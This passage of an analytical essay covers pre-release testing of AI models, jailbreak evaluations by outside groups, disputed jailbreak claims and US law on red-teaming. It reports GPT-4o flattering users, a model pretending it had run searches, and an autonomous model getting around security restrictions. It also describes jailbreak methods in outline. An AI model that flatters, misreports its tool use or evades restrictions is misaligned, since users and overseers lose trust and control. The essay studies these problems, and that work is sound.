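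OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, from disallowed sexual content to lying about the use of tools. The researchers fixed their main forecasts before looking at the real rates. The simulation got the direction of change right in 12 of the 13 cases where the real rate of disallowed content changed by at least half between one model and the next. OpenAI's usual test, which reuses prompts that had caused trouble before, got 7 right. The simulation's reported typical error across several models was a factor of 1.5.

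However, a simpler forecast, that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the model before it, was about as accurate overall, because most rates had hardly changed. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average error was no lower, so the results did not support the hypothesis Williams and colleagues had registered in advance, that the simulation would beat this simpler forecast. The simulation did better on the larger changes, which matter more, and was more accurate for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rate changed by at least half.

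The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as many. Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulated system and the real one. They calculate that with a perfect copy of the real system, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Calculator hacking had first appeared with GPT-5.1, and a later run of the audit on simulated GPT-5.1 conversations did find it. OpenAI could therefore have caught this failure before release, but finding one fairly common behaviour is weak evidence that the audit would catch others.

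Models are also less likely to recognize a replayed conversation as a test than a conventional evaluation. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use, it called 5.4% of the real ones tests, 5.1% of the replayed ones, and about 99% or more of those from conventional evaluations.

An agent that works with tools is harder to simulate, because its behaviour depends on files and websites that have changed since the original conversation. Running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a second model imitate the tools' responses, and gave it the old conversation, a copy of the relevant code and records of past tool use. Another model then tried to pick out the genuine session from each pair. It chose the imitation 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.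 The sessions came from OpenAI's own staff, so they don't show what the public would ask agents to do.

For the rarest failures, replaying is no better than other sampling. OpenAI says it cannot measure failures rarer than one in 200,000 messages this way. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues also warn that good results within the GPT-5 series do not show that the method would still work after a sudden jump in what models can do, since people would then use them for new things.

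Outsiders can make similar but less accurate forecasts with public data. WildChat is a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, published with the participants' consent. Forecasts from 100,000 of these conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent private data. For misconduct such as deception, the WildChat forecasts were off by a factor of about 2.5 when graders could read the model's chain of thought and about 3.1 when they could not, as most outsiders could not. The difference between 2.5 and 3.1 may be due to chance. At Fable 5's launch price, 100,000 replies of 500 tokens each would cost about $2,500 in output, which an academic group could afford.

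All of this depends on records of how people used earlier models. Each public release therefore provides material for testing the next model, which supports the case for learning from use. But being able to test a model with earlier records also weakens the claim that a provider has to release that model to learn how it will behave.

### GPT-4o's flattery

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered its users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people towards impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes how ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger when a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for them.

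OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests required before a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the favourable results despite the testers' unease and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

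The training had a similar bias. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. The company believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see from early use and user feedback that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the worst of the behaviour. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The withdrawal was complete about five days after the rollout began.

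In this episode the model's whole manner had changed, so a few hundred conversations would probably have been enough to show the problem if anyone had been scoring them for flattery. People often cite the episode as proof that only wide use reveals some failures, but it was not a rare failure of the kind in the table above. The small trial used real people, but its result was misleading because it recorded whether they liked the answers. The wider release added many more people, who talked about the model's behaviour without being limited to the company's own questions. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the metrics are good.

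### The argument for releasing in order to learn

OpenAI follows a policy it calls iterative deployment, in which it releases a model, watches how people use it, and applies what it learns to the next one. Two years after it first let outside developers use GPT-3, OpenAI wrote that real-world deployment had taught it things about misuse that it could not have learned otherwise. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* adds that a gradual transition to very capable AI gives people and institutions time to understand and regulate the technology, which a sudden one would not.

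OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* gives the fullest statement of the argument for release. The company once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at all cognitive tasks, to arrive suddenly. On that view, today's models offer little practice for AGI, and extra caution with them makes sense. OpenAI now expects a continuous series of increasingly useful systems. It reasons that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, and concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

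The argument for releasing a model to find its failures holds only if some failures appear only in wide use, the early failures are tolerable, the provider sees and fixes them, and the lessons carry over to later models.

There is good evidence that use reveals failures that tests miss, but the use need not be public. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. When staff began using it under monitoring, it got around security restrictions in ways that none of the company's tests had covered. OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, added monitoring of whole sessions, and restored limited use. OpenAI rightly presents this as a success for iterative deployment, but a few monitored users inside the company were enough. Public release adds uses that nobody inside the company would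 think of, and enough conversations to expose failures that occur at rates of one in a million or less.

The same case shows that some dangers arise during a model's development, too early for lessons from public use to help prevent harm. Mediafax's *Sam Altman se alătură șefului Anthropic și cere un ritm mai lent* reports that in September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said AI companies had designed their older safety policies when the main worry was what would happen after a model's public release. More autonomous models have changed that, and OpenAI now also makes explicit safety assessments before training runs that it expects to increase a model's abilities significantly.

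Whether early failures are tolerable depends on how severe they are. In an October 2026 interview with Politico, reported in Dnews' *Ο Σαμ Άλτμαν επιμένει να πάρουμε το ρίσκο με την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, Altman argued that the world should accept some bad things in return for the benefits of AI and for keeping power in people's hands. He would refuse a bargain that promised no major cyberattacks, misuse or fraud, because he expects people to do far more good than harm with AI. But he does not accept truly catastrophic risks, including a serious loss of control over AI.

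One objection to releasing a model to find its failures is that withdrawing it later does not undo the harm it has already done. In the example of a flaw that appears once in ten million conversations, about a hundred failures happen before the first report, and ten more each day until the provider fixes it. That is an acceptable way to find a bug if each failure is a rude poem, but no later correction can make up for even one failure that gives a capable group working help with a biological weapon.

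OpenAI answers this objection by restricting release when the stakes are higher. *How we think about safety and alignment* accepts that a model's risks may one day outweigh its benefits, and suggests limiting such a model to constrained settings or trusted users. OpenAI applied this approach to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, when it planned a general release but limited access to the model's most advanced cybersecurity capabilities. This largely meets the objection if the safeguards hold. It also means OpenAI does not rely on learning from public use where the harm would be worst.

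Release decisions also depend on who has the burden of proof. Miles Brundage, who used to lead OpenAI's policy research, criticised the same statement for subtly favouring release unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger, as Fortune (2025) reports. The statistics partly support his complaint. A provider can rarely produce such evidence for a rare failure before release, because its tests will usually be clean whether or not the failure exists. If clean tests are enough to permit release, models with rare but dangerous failures will usually be released.

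Users also have not agreed to take part in an experiment. OpenAI did not announce the GPT-4o update because it expected the change to be subtle. It has since promised to announce such updates with their known limitations, and plans in some cases to try new versions first on volunteers. This solves part of the problem, but volunteers are a smaller and probably more enthusiastic group than the public, and they cannot consent for people whom others defraud with the model's help. OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* states that everyone affected by AI should have a significant say in how it develops, and that first-hand experience helps people take part in that discussion. Taking part may give people influence over later models, but it does not mean they have consented to the risks of the current one.

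A provider is most likely to see and fix failures when users dislike what happened to them. With misuse, the first people to learn of a weakness may be those who want to exploit it, and they keep quiet, so attackers can learn of it before the provider does. Defenders of release can answer that providers do not depend on user reports, because they can monitor traffic, block accounts and change safeguards within hours. Jones and colleagues suggest that a provider could also keep forecasting during deployment, using the highest elicitation probability seen so far as a warning of how close the model is to a given failure. None of these measures works for copies of open weights on other people's machines, and on a hosted model they work best against attacks that resemble earlier ones.

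In the same statement, OpenAI calls what it learns from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones, which is more cautious than its slogan. The evidence so far that such lessons carry over is mildly encouraging. Old conversations predicted the behaviour of new GPT-5 models fairly well, and OpenAI reports that improving its long-running model on tests drawn from real incidents made it safer in actual use. But that model had got around restrictions that had stopped its predecessors, so years of experience with those predecessors had not prepared the company for it.

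OpenAI has since moved further towards requiring proof in advance. Its essay for ChatGPT's fourth anniversary on 30 November 2026, summarised in Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, proposes that developers should have to show sufficient safeguards before they pass each new capability threshold. Under such a rule, a provider could use what it learned from public use of one model as evidence that its safeguards were ready for the next, but it could not pass the threshold first and find out afterwards whether they were.

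## What outsiders have found in released models

A company that must show its safeguards are ready has an interest in the result, so tests by people it did not hire are stronger evidence. In July 2026 FAR.AI, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, California, published such a test of four publicly released models. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tried 1,500 prepared attacks on each model through the provider's own API, as any paying customer could have done.

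### Four models, 1,500 attacks each

The researchers built the attacks from 67 components, most of them adapted from published papers, code repositories and online forums. A computer combined components at random to make 1,000 attacks, and one experienced red-teamer built the other 500. None of the attacks changed in response to the model's replies.

They then wrote 360 harmful requests to try the attacks on, with 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. An attack first had to work on at least half of a small sample of requests in a domain, then on at least half of a larger sample. Attacks that passed both stages were tried on all 72 requests, and those that worked on at least three quarters of them counted as universal jailbreaks.

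| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Total | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | 448 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | 249 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200, if one exists |

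More than three quarters of the expert's attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal in at least one domain, compared with about 6% of the random ones. Both sets of attacks worked best against the same models in the same domains, so the expert did not uncover new kinds of weakness, and a cheap random search was enough to show where the safeguards were weak. FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain alone at $24. All these prices assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what a criminal would pay.

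An AI model graded the answers, and the team checked its grades against human judgement on 600 examples. The grader wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless answers and missed 23.6% of the real successes. If those error rates held throughout, an attack that worked on 75% of requests would have scored only about 58%, and an attack would have needed to work on about 98% of requests to reach the 75% threshold. The counts for Grok and Gemini are therefore probably too low. Some attacks could also work most of the time on the other two models, even though their counts were zero.

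Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, responded that the results are not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety, because jailbreaks differ in severity. He has a point, since Timm and colleagues checked whether answers were specific and relevant but not whether they were correct or would help an attacker. They reply that jailbroken frontier models lose little ability, according to newer research, and that differences in answer quality could hardly explain a gap of 448 to none.

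Some outside evidence supports the ranking. F5 Labs' *Capability is closing the open-closed gap. Security is not* gives Grok 4.5 the lowest score on the security firm's own index, 45.20, compared with 70.28 for its predecessor, Grok 4.3. FAR.AI's comparison of the two versions is more mixed. The expert found 10 universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but the newer model did no better in the other four domains.

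### The Minimal Standard for Safeguards

FAR.AI published its test together with a proposed rule, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Version 1.0 covers help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It calls for reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards that prevent any known or easily discovered version of the listed attacks from reliably getting usable help from the model. Several providers already use such defences and have described them publicly, so a model that fails the standard is open to attacks that other providers have learned to stop. Even a model that passes may still be insecure, because the list leaves out many attacks.

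The argument for a common minimum standard is that if one model refuses to help an attacker, the attacker can try another. Fable 5's safeguards do little to prevent an attack if Grok 4.5 will give the same help for $58 worth of effort. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems, or use it to decide which models need the closest testing.

A minimum safeguard standard for hosted models would still leave attackers with open weights. FAR.AI used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model, to draft its harmful requests. AISI estimates that DeepSeek-V4-Pro and another leading open model match the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months before them. If that gap holds, strong safeguards on every hosted model would give defenders only some months to prepare before attackers could get a new cyber skill from an open model.

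The standard also depends on what the leading companies do. It is demanding in 2026 because Anthropic and OpenAI have spent more than a year improving layered defences. If they had not, it would be much less demanding, however dangerous the models had become.

### Why "none found" does not mean "none exists"

Days before FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI published a less reassuring account of the model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks in every round of its testing and often needed only hours to develop one. Some of the jailbreaks let the model work through long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits, with no apparent loss of ability. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each jailbreak before launch, but AISI expected further testing to turn up similar ones.

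This is OpenAI's summary, and AISI's blog has no post about these tests. But the finding reflects badly on OpenAI's safeguards, so the company had little reason to exaggerate it.

FAR.AI and AISI can both be right, because they searched in different ways. FAR.AI prepared its attacks in advance and sent them unchanged. Timm and colleagues deliberately excluded attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which take more resources but work better against well-defended systems. They excluded by name one such attack, an automated method announced in February 2026 that AISI said could generate universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

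OpenAI also gave AISI the exact wording of the safety policy, the written reasoning of the AI monitor that decides what to block, and an immediate report of how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. AISI could therefore find out which layer had caught an attempt and why, then change the next attempt accordingly, whereas a customer whose request fails learns little about the reason.

The tasks also differed. FAR.AI scored text answers in a chat, while some of AISI's jailbreaks had to keep working through long sessions in which the model used tools. The timing may also have mattered, since OpenAI had worked on AISI's jailbreaks before FAR.AI began testing the released model.

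Even among the attacks FAR.AI's own method can generate, many universal ones could exist although its test found none. The test tried 1,000 random attacks from a pool of more than 100 million possible combinations. By the rule of thumb from the previous section, no successes in 1,000 tries means, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 0.3% of such attacks are universal, but 0.3% of 100 million is still 300,000. The $14,200 figure also depends on the size of the search. If FAR.AI had tried 10,000 random attacks on the same model and again found nothing, its minimum cost would have been roughly ten times as high.

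Outside testers also got different results with GPT-5.5, the previous OpenAI model. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in it either. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI found one for malicious cyber requests after six hours of work and could not verify OpenAI's final fix.

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about universal jailbreaks, Davies reported that testers had broken every system they tried, but that the time they needed for some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. More capable models were not reliably harder to break, since differences in capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in resistance. Davies credited the improvement to engineering work on safeguards. The added time is a real obstacle, and it fits Anthropic's aim of making universal jailbreaks slow and difficult rather than impossible.

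OpenAI gave four private red-teaming organisations similar visibility into GPT-5.6's safeguards for more than a month from 3 June, and says that it dealt with everything they found before launch. Customers can conclude from this that OpenAI acted on the reports, but they learn little about how many weaknesses remained, particularly as AISI still expected to find more.

### What crowds add

Companies and researchers have also invited large numbers of people to attack models at the same time. At the DEF CON hacker convention in Las Vegas in August 2023, more than 2,200 people took 50-minute turns attacking eight language models. They held over 17,000 conversations, and judges accepted about 2,700 of them, or roughly 15%, as successful attacks. The tasks ranged from extracting a hidden credit card number to getting a model to state falsehoods. Models at that time had few of the layered defences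 that now protect Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the success rate is mainly of historical interest.

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of Claude with new classifiers that it had not yet built into its products. Participants had to get the model to answer eight forbidden questions, most of them about chemical weapons. Anthropic reported that 339 participants sent more than 300,000 messages and spent an estimated 3,700 hours in about a week. Four people got through all eight questions, one of them with a single universal jailbreak.

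Before that, 183 invited testers had been offered cash to break an earlier prototype and had found no universal jailbreak in an estimated 3,000 hours. The public testers later succeeded in a similar amount of time, but the prototype was a harder target because it refused far more requests, including many harmless ones. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of opening the test to everyone from the effect of loosening the classifiers.

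Anthropic's challenge suggests that few people can break a well-defended model. About 1% of the participants finished, and the company could hardly have known beforehand which ones would. Opening a test to strangers is a way to find such people. Anthropic first put these classifiers on a public model three months later, with Claude Opus 4. Timm and colleagues count them among the defences behind the strong results of 2026.

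A larger competition in March and April 2025, run by the security company Gray Swan with AISI's support, tested AI agents, which can take actions such as sending messages or making payments. Nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 agents to break their rules, for example by leaking private data. More than 60,000 attempts, or about 3%, succeeded. That low rate offers little protection against an attacker who can easily retry, because nearly all the agents broke most of the rules under test within 10 to 100 attempts.

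Crowds find jailbreaks less efficiently than experts do. FAR.AI's single red-teamer produced 231 universal jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro from 500 attacks, and AISI's specialists needed only hours against a much harder target. But crowds produce more varied attacks, and enough of them to estimate how often attacks succeed and whether they transfer between models. The Gray Swan organisers could test for transfer because thousands of attacks had worked, and they found that many did transfer. A small expert team may find one excellent jailbreak and still be unable to estimate well how likely other attackers are to succeed.

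### Two disputed claims

Shortly after Fable 5's release in June 2026, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed on X to have "liberated" it. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny included screenshots in the post and claimed that the model had given useful answers on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Pliny also published what was supposedly the model's system prompt.

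Anthropic denied that this was a jailbreak of its safety systems. It told SecurityWeek that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5, and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. A wider review of recent use had found no sign that anyone had got past the safeguards to obtain truly dangerous content. In Anthropic's view, Pliny had talked the model out of its conversational refusals, which is possible with nearly all language models, but had not defeated the separate classifiers that guard against the worst harms.

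Part of the disagreement is over what "jailbreak" means. Pliny may well have achieved one if it means getting a model to answer after it has refused. Anthropic's stricter definition requires getting past the classifiers and obtaining meaningful help with a weapon or a serious cyberattack, and screenshots of general information do not show that. This definition suits a discussion of catastrophic risk. It is less suited to psychological manipulation, one of the topics on Pliny's list, where a model's own refusals may be most of the protection.

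The factual part of the dispute is harder for outsiders to settle. Some of the answers may have come from the fallback model, Opus 4.8, and a screenshot may not show which model answered. Only Anthropic can check its logs to find out. Both sides also have a stake in the answer, since a successful jailbreak brings Pliny attention and Anthropic gains customers if there was none. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper criticizes this arrangement, in which companies judge reports about their own models in private and have a reason to play down their seriousness. Anthropic's denial is plausible, but it is still one party's account. It fits FAR.AI's result a month later, although by then Anthropic had added another cyber classifier after a separate report from researchers at Amazon.

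The second claim came from AIM Intelligence, a company in Seoul. In a press release of 11 February 2026, *Leading AI Model Claude Opus 4.6 Bypassed in 30 Minutes*, it announced that its team had got past the safeguards of Claude Opus 4.6 and obtained detailed instructions for making sarin and smallpox virus. It described the weakness as "near-universal". The company did not say how many requests it had tried, how many had worked, or whether anyone with the relevant expertise had read the answers. It sells automated red-teaming and protective software for AI systems, so alarming findings help promote its products.

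AIM Intelligence believed its attack worked because a change in training had made Opus 4.6 refuse less often. The model refused only 14% of queries about AI safety research, down from about 60%. AIM Intelligence may be right, but these figures don't cover requests about weapons, and it published no experiment linking the two.

The press release gives little evidence for its claim of a quick jailbreak of Opus 4.6, but that alone is not a reason to dismiss the claim, which would fit earlier findings. FAR.AI's newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025) reports critical weaknesses in the safeguards of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, including those for biological and chemical weapons, and says the group helped OpenAI and Anthropic address them. The press release doesn't make clear whether the attack on Opus 4.6 worked once or nearly every time, or whether the answers would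 have been useful in a laboratory.

### What would make a jailbreak claim checkable

Such claims have no accepted standard of proof. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, notes that the field has no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models. Still, the cases above show what information a reader would need to assess such a claim.

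A claim about a released model should name the model version, the product and the date. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* shows that the July and August versions of GPT-5.6 Sol have the same name. The tester should also confirm which model wrote each answer.

A screenshot of one dangerous answer doesn't show that an attacker could rely on the method, because it might be the best result of a thousand attempts. Testers should choose the set of requests and define success before they start, then report the failures as well so that readers can see the success rate.

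Severity is the hardest part to establish, because a convincing answer may be wrong or may repeat a textbook. OpenAI has shown one way to measure it for cyber tasks. It spent over 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for GPT-5.6 jailbreaks, then tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of exercises with software vulnerabilities. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, against 83.6% for the model without the jailbreak, so the attack barely reduced its skill. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of tasks at first and on none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, though that result applies only to this attack. A comparable test is much harder to run for biology, because following a recipe for smallpox to check it would be too dangerous, so experts have to judge the answers by reading them.

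Finally, someone other than the claimant and the provider should repeat the test. Publishing a working jailbreak would help attackers, so the retest has to happen privately. FAR.AI removed the operational details from its public report but sent the full version to the companies and offers it to government bodies, safety institutes and established researchers on request.

| | Pliny on Fable 5 | AIM Intelligence on Opus 4.6 | FAR.AI on four models | AISI on GPT-5.6 Sol |
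|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version and date | June 2026, but Anthropic says another model wrote some answers | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Named models, with test weeks and settings | Several rounds before launch, with no version identifiers published |
| Success rate | None reported | None reported | Yes, with a fixed set of requests | None published, but jailbreaks found in every round |
| Severity | Anthropic says the information was general and public | Asserted by the company | Graders checked detail and relevance, not accuracy | Skill appeared intact on public cyber benchmarks |
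| Check by others | Anthropic rejected the claim | None reported | Full report open to vetted readers | OpenAI worked to reproduce the jailbreaks |

### What each finding required

FAR.AI relied on public access to compare four competitors' products under nearly identical conditions and publish results that embarrassed two of the companies. Testing by invitation would have required all four to agree, and any of them might have asked to approve the text. FAR.AI did not need to see how the safeguards worked internally, because it was testing how well the released products withstand attacks that many people could assemble.

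AISI began testing GPT-5.6 Sol before launch, so its work did not require a public release. It had privileged access to the monitor's reasoning and the classifier labels, which probably saved it a great deal of time. How much that access mattered is uncertain, because OpenAI has not published a trial in which equally skilled testers attacked the same safeguards with an ordinary account. But someone who later came across the same jailbreak would need only an account to use it for as long as it worked, so a provider should take such findings seriously even though real attackers cannot see what AISI saw.

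Anthropic's 2025 challenge falls between the two. Anthropic invited the public to attack its new classifiers before adding them to its products, so a company can test safeguards this way before relying on them. But a week of attempts at eight fixed questions is a narrower test than months of ordinary use, and the participants knew exactly what Anthropic wanted them to try.

Public access let Pliny attack Fable 5 within days of its launch, but checking where the answers came from required logs that only Anthropic held. The claim about Opus 4.6 would have been easier to check. An independent expert with an ordinary account and AIM Intelligence's prompts could have repeated the attack while the same safeguards were in place, counted how often it worked, and read the model's answers.

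## Permission to test: terms of service, the law and safe harbours

An independent expert who wanted to repeat AIM Intelligence's attack on Claude Opus 4.6 would technically have needed only an account. But Anthropic's usage policy, as revised in September 2025, forbids jailbreaking its models without prior authorisation.

Someone who attacks a model without permission can lose their account or face a lawsuit from the provider or a criminal charge. Researchers have repeatedly lost accounts. The risks of a lawsuit and a criminal charge matter mostly because researchers fear them and US law is unclear on both.

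### What the providers' rules forbid

In July 2023 several leading AI companies promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report weaknesses in their systems. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, summarises a 2024 review of seven top developers' policies and reports that none gave outside researchers comprehensive protection. Some paid for reports of security flaws, but their terms of service did not let researchers jailbreak systems like ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, even to assess threats to US national security. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for outside researchers to be protected.

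The rules that five large providers published between September 2024 and October 2025 still left permission largely to the company.

| Provider and document | What it forbids | Exception in the text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, usage policies (October 2025) | Circumventing safeguards, and "unsolicited safety testing" | None for uninvited research |
| Anthropic, usage policy (September 2025) | Deliberately bypassing guardrails to get harmful outputs | Prior authorisation from Anthropic |
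| Google, prohibited use policy for generative AI (December 2024) | Getting round abuse protections or safety filters | Google may make exceptions, for example for scientific or educational reasons |
| Meta, acceptable use policy for Llama 3.2 (September 2024) | Deliberately circumventing or removing safety measures | None for research |
| xAI, acceptable use policy (January 2025) | Circumventing safeguards | Members of an official red team, or people with xAI's approval |

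Companies often revise these documents, so a tester has to check the version in force. Google's wording is the most favourable to researchers because it allows exceptions for scientific reasons, but Google still decides who gets one. Meta's rule covers a model that people can run on their own machines, where Meta cannot enforce it by closing an account.

Much useful testing, such as asking a model 3,000 ordinary medical questions and counting the dangerous answers, doesn't break rules against bypassing safeguards. OpenAI's ban on unsolicited safety testing is broader and, read literally, would cover even this. A project like FAR.AI's 1,500 prepared attacks on each model does try to bypass safeguards, so under rules like these it can go ahead only if the provider consents or chooses not to enforce them.

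### Closed accounts and blocked requests

Providers rarely need a court to enforce their terms, because they can close a user's account. In January 2024 the scientist Gary Marcus and the film artist Reid Southen reported that the image service Midjourney had banned Southen after he published evidence that it reproduced scenes from well-known films. Southen opened another account, published more results, and lost that account too.

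In *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) examined six developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and interviewed outside researchers. They found that the developers could suspend people running evaluations as part of ordinary enforcement, and that few had an adequate appeals process. A ban can stop a study halfway through, and if the provider retires the model version before an appeal succeeds, nobody can finish the study.

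Automated safeguards also block work that breaks no rules. Some independent safety researchers have complained that Fable 5's classifiers block harmless research on how small models learn, and that its cyber safeguards interfere with research on keeping AI agents under control. Others doing similar work report no trouble, so it is hard to tell how common the problem is. Anthropic adjusts some safeguards according to how much it trusts an account. A provider that does this may start to suspect that a researcher who keeps triggering its classifiers is an attacker.

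### Computer crime law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, the main US law against hacking, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access, and it lets some victims sue. A jailbreaker uses a valid account to send text to a service that accepts text, which does not look much like breaking in. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their access when they obtain information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they use permitted access for a forbidden purpose. That ruling helps researchers, but the Court left open whether a contract alone can put part of a computer off limits, so a provider could still argue that its terms of service do so.

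Since 2022 the Justice Department's policy has been not to charge people under the Act for good-faith security research. CyberScoop reports that HackerOne, a security company that runs bug bounty programmes for other organisations, is now trying to get industry to offer similar protection to people who study flaws in AI systems.

The word "security" may exclude some research into harmful AI behaviour. A researcher who makes a chatbot reveal another customer's messages has found a security flaw, but one who shows that it gives worse legal advice to women, or encourages someone with an eating disorder, may not have. In April 2024, HackerOne's *Request to Develop a Charging Policy under the CFAA* (2024) asked the department to protect research into these other harms as well. Later that year the department announced that it was exploring the idea. HackerOne (2025) repeated the request in comments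 to the White House science office, warning that the existing policy does not explicitly cover such work.

Even a wider policy would give researchers limited reassurance. It would guide federal prosecutors, who could later change it, and companies could still sue. I'd be surprised if a federal prosecutor pursued a sociologist for measuring a chatbot's political bias, but a university lawyer who has to approve the study may want firmer assurance than that.

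### Section 1201 and the Copyright Office

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Chatbots run on software, which copyright can protect, so researchers worried that getting past a safeguard might break this law. Every three years the Librarian of Congress, on the advice of the Copyright Office, can grant temporary exemptions. In the round that ended in October 2024, academics and industry groups asked for an exemption for research on AI "trustworthiness", which covers bias, discrimination and other harmful outputs. The Justice Department supported protection for such research.

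The U.S. Copyright Office refused a proposed exemption for AI security research, as IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported. Its reasoning still favoured researchers, because the Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) concluded that the methods they had described probably did not violate section 1201.

The Office considered three kinds of barrier. A login does control access, and hacking one could break the law. But under the view most federal district courts have taken, a banned researcher who opens a new account and signs in with valid details is not circumventing the login. A rate limit, which caps how many requests a user can send in a given time, does not control access, because it requires the user only to slow down, not to enter a password or similar information. Filters, hidden instructions and safety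 training do not control access either, because an almost unlimited variety of prompts will pass through them, and the system processes a jailbreak prompt the same way as any other.

The Office added that it was only placing this conduct outside section 1201, not approving it. It also called parts of the evidence thin, and its reading does not bind courts. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* argues that a researcher threatened with a section 1201 lawsuit could still use the decision in defence. The article, written by people who had campaigned for the exemption, acknowledges that breaking encryption for AI research unrelated to security probably remains illegal and that the decision does not affect the CFAA.

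The Office's other reason for refusing applies well beyond copyright. Researchers had complained of bans, usage caps and models that changed mid-study, but these all follow from the provider's control of its own service, and an exemption from section 1201 would remove none of them. The petitioners' draft even limited the exemption to people acting with authorisation from the system's owner or operator, so it would not have helped a researcher whom the provider had refused.

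The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) groups the new petitions for the next round into ten classes, with comments due between 7 December 2026 and 22 March 2027. The overview does not say whether any class covers AI research. The Office intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices. The exemption for security research, which Blaze and Bellovin petitioned to renew, should therefore continue until October 2030 if the Librarian agrees.

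### No lawsuit and no ban

A legal safe harbour is a promise or rule that a good-faith researcher will not face a lawsuit or prosecution for testing. A technical safe harbour is a promise that the provider will not close the researcher's account or otherwise shut the research out. A researcher with only legal protection may lose the account before there is anything to publish, while technical protection alone lets the researcher finish the study but does not prevent the provider from threatening legal action afterwards.

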